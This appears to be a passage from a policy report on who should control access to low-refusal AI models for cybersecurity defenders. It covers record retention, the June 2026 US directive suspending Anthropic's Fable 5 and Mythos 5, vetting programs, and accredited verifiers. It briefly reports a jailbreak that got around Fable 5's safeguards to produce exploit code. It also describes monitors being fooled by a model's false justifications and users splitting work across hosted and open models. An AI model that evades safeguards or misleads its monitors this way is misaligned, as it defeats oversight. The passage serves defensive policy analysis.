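Suppose a port operator reports an attack, and the receipts show that the eight-person penetration-testing firm was developing an exploit at the same time. The provider asks only for the records of that work. If they show an authorized test of a hospital, the firm keeps its access. If the firm has found a way to destroy the records, the provider cannot learn what they contained, but it can close the firm's account because destroying them broke the agreement.

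Under this design, a request for records warns the suspect, who may also control where they are stored. For work on a client's systems, the client could hold the records instead. A hospital that hires testers, for example, has a good reason to preserve them and could check whether the testers stayed within its network. Receipts also reveal when a company was working on a security problem, so the provider should restrict who can see them.

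A provider would also find it harder to search many customers' records for a new pattern. It could send the search to each customer's storage and receive only the matches, but the auditor would have to confirm that customers had run it. Longer retention would matter most for these searches. A year of encrypted records would have covered both the January case and the events that began in May.

None of this helps a team that isn't allowed to send material to a provider. For other customers, the terms should depend on which safeguards remain. A customer with ordinary safeguards can reasonably ask for zero retention, but one that also wants fewer refusals should accept some form of recoverable record, because otherwise the provider gives up two protections at once.

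### What current controls cannot reveal

Logs show what a user asked, but not why. Anthropic could describe the chikungunya proposal and the attempts at concealment, but could not determine the researchers' purpose. It would have even less evidence of purpose for an approved user who gives a true name, works from the right network and asks plausible questions.

A provider also can't see how an answer is used after the model gives it. A tester may use an exploit in an authorized demonstration and later sell it, and the provider's logs would look the same if the tester had never sold it. A user can also do the innocent-looking parts of a project with a hosted model and the rest with an open model on a private computer.

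Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring may become harder when models give invalid justifications for what they do. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning and accepts the explanation "these people are simulated" could let an attack on real people continue. Monitors should therefore check the target independently, for example by comparing each outgoing connection with a list of approved systems. This check would detect an agent that leaves its approved scope, but not a user who put someone else's system on the list.

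## Who should decide on access, companies or governments?

Companies should keep deciding how much each of their models refuses, but outside verifiers should check the applicants. The law should give anyone turned away a right to appeal. Government licenses make sense only for the few kinds of access that could do the most harm. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, defenders lost access within hours. The first to regain it waited two weeks, and the government published no standard that other developers could follow.

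### How companies decide today

OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own conditions for access and can change them at any time, so the same applicant can get different answers. Anthropic could approve the eight-person testing firm described earlier, while OpenAI's terms seem to exclude the firm's work for clients. Neither company appears to let applicants appeal to anyone outside the company.

The companies have also disagreed about how many defenders to admit. In April, OpenAI was relying less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals. Anthropic had started Project Glasswing with about 50 participants. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic added 150 more from 15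 countries on June 2 but declined to name them. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic, a private company, was choosing which foreign hospitals and power companies could use a model it considered too dangerous for the public. It knew the model better than any regulator and could cut off a customer who misused it. But a hospital that Anthropic passed over had no way to find out why.

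### The directive of June 12 and its reversal

The US government began with a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other partners got them. Officials would also help select the "trusted partners" who got early access. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

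A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export license. The license requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Some Glasswing members could still use an older version, Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to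 Mythos*.

The administration and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic maintained that the weakness was minor, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the method added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, though Anthropic had a stake in the result of its own tests.

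On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the letter cleared more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. On the same day, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were.

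Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Defenders who relied on the public model therefore got back a version that wrongly refused more requests.

### What the episode shows about government as a licensor

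The government could stop access much faster than it could restore it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods that inspectors can trace by serial number. That is a strong objection to controlling downloaded weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the provider's servers. Anthropic shut both models down the same evening, but it had no way to separate the users the government was worried about from everyone else.

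Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 because of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, even though Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards. The government may have had separate concerns about foreign users of Mythos 5, but it did not explain any publicly.

The government's stated reasons also depended on who was speaking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the first letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that two days later a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. In the letter of June 26, quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government "to address risks". Another developer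 could not tell from any of these statements how serious a weakness has to be before the government acts.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, had assessed the risk. The government therefore had access to technical expertise, but outsiders could not check how it had used that expertise.

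The directive's legal basis is also in doubt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but an appeals process would serve small defenders better than a federal lawsuit.

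Foreign defenders fared worst. The June 26 letter covered foreign employees of the cleared institutions, so a Canadian analyst at a cleared American bank could use Mythos 5 while one at a Toronto hospital could not. The day after the letter, it was still unclear which companies would get access (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Even after Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's international partners.

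An emergency letter is better evidence of what governments do without a licensing law than of how a proper licensing system would perform, because Congress could require reasons, deadlines and appeals.

### Government influence without a license

A week before the directive, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff "without delay" and to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on. Private defenders get no such protection, and neither the memorandum nor the executive order gives anyone a right they can enforce in court.

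The memorandum complicates the case for making the government a licensor. A provider's power to cut off a user is one of the main safeguards of hosted access, and the government wants to be exempt from it. The government is also a large customer that has disputes with its suppliers. Rozenshtein notes that after the June directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated by recalling that the Pentagon had already "kicked" Anthropic out. An official with the power to withhold a license might use it to win a contract dispute.

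Companies now have reason to consult officials even where the law does not require it. Kessler told the committee that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary that process is. Anthropic and the US government already jointly review applications for Specialized Access, the company's highest tier. Officials may know about threats that a company cannot see, but an applicant who is turned down may not know whether the company or the government objected.

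Companies can also deny access to allied governments. In September, Anthropic reportedly declined to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar US organizations got it. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release tests. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. It is unclear whether the US government played any part in the decision.

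### Which laws already apply to suppliers?

No general law in the US, EU or UK appears to require a company to vet customers before supplying a low-refusal model. Several laws could still apply to a company that supplied one to anyone who asked.

In the US, the June executive order tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. To convict an AI supplier of aiding such a crime, prosecutors would generally have to prove that it meant to help, not just that it was careless. Sanctions law is stricter, because a company can face civil penalties for serving a sanctioned person even if it did not know who the customer was. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could breach it by promising customer checks in that plan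 and then skipping them.

The EU's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that offered such a model without refusals or customer checks would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk of misuse. But someone who strips the refusals from an open model would usually escape these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and removing refusals takes far less.

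The UK has no equivalent AI law, but section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply an "article" believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. An article can be a program or data, so the offence could cover downloaded weights. It is less clear whether it covers hosted access. A supplier that ignored repeated warnings about a customer would face more legal risk than one that never monitored its customers, which gives a careless company a reason not to monitor. A statutory duty to check customers would remove that incentive.

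### What companies and critics propose

OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, proposes wide access for trusted defenders. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, the plan would extend the company's own vetting program to federal, state and local government, firms that protect many downstream users, and smaller infrastructure providers. Government and industry would coordinate, but OpenAI would still run the program. The plan would help small defenders and also bring OpenAI more customers.

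Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic has an interest in equal rules, since the June controls took its models off the market while OpenAI's stayed on sale. Anthropic is also drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow. An agreed scale would have given both sides a common standard to argue from in June, but companies that sell models should not have the final say on it.

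In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026), Cory Ondrejka, chief technology officer of the military software company Onebrief, argues for a defender access regime and a national range for testing AI systems. He discloses that Onebrief has a commercial interest in both, and accepts that stolen credentials and insiders would remain a danger.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, warns that developers will be "looking over their shoulder" for creative enforcement. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer with no evident commercial stake, wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Both object to officials improvising, though they differ on how much government should do.

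### Three arrangements compared

Accredited verifiers would be a middle option between company programs and a license. A public body would approve organizations to check defenders' identity, qualifications and record, and every participating company would accept the result. Anthropic already accepts recognized accreditation as evidence from penetration-testing firms.

| | Company programs | Accredited verifiers | Statutory license |
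|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on the model, weaker on the applicant's profession | Can specialize in one profession | Can use secret intelligence, but may lack technical staff |
| Speed | Days or weeks for each company | Slow once, then quick everywhere | Probably slowest, except in an emergency |
| Appeal | To the same company | To the accrediting body | To a tribunal or court |
| Consistency | Rules differ between companies | One standard | One standard, if politics stays out of it |
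| Privacy | Every company collects documents | One verifier holds the documents | The government learns who is studying what |
| Competition | A provider can turn away a rival | Verifiers may compete by being lenient | High fixed costs favor large firms |
| Small and foreign defenders | Depends on each company's priorities | Local verifiers can judge local evidence | Likely to favor domestic institutions |

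Relying on one verifier would make decisions consistent, but it would shut more honest applicants out of every company's models. Suppose three companies each wrongly reject 10% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent. Only 1 honest applicant in 1,000 would be rejected by all three. If the companies relied on one verifier with the same error rate, 100 in 1,000 would be. However, a single verifier would let in fewer impostors. If each company wrongly approved 5% of impostors, about 14% would get access from at least one company, compared with 5% under one verifier, although those 5% could then use all three companies' models. Real companies look at similar evidence and make similar mistakes, so the differences would be smaller.

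Honest applicants need a choice of verifiers and a way to appeal. Verifiers should give written reasons for their decisions, and someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. Applicants should have to disclose earlier rejections so that they can't quietly try one verifier after another. The accrediting body should recheck a sample of approvals and remove verifiers that are too lenient, because applicants will otherwise favor whichever one asks the fewest questions.

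Privacy is a strong reason not to require a general license. A charity that looks for government spyware on activists' phones needs help with malware analysis, but it may be investigating the government that would issue its license. A verifier could confirm the charity's record and tell the provider only which tier it qualifies for. The provider would still see the charity's requests, so limits on retaining and sharing them would matter just as much.

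Verifiers could also help the six-person laboratory in a poor country, whose free email accounts and short publication list would count against it if it applied to companies directly. A regional public-health body could inspect the laboratory once, so that it wouldn't have to apply separately to several American companies. Providers are the obvious ones to pay for the inspection, since they would save the cost of doing their own. Verification would not help if the US government barred foreign access again.

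A government license is easier to justify for holding a copy of a closed model's weights than for using a hosted model. Few organizations would need a copy, a leak could be permanent, and inspectors already do similar work in pathogen laboratories. With hosted models, the provider can withdraw access if a verifier makes a mistake, so months of government review would usually hurt defenders more than it helped.

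Governments also need the power to suspend a model in an emergency, but Congress should define that power. It could require the government to give the company written reasons within three days, publish a summary, and get a court's approval to extend the suspension beyond two weeks. Defenders in any country who have already passed the checks should keep their access unless the government can show that the danger comes from them. Under that rule, Glasswing partners could have kept using Mythos 5 in June while Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards.
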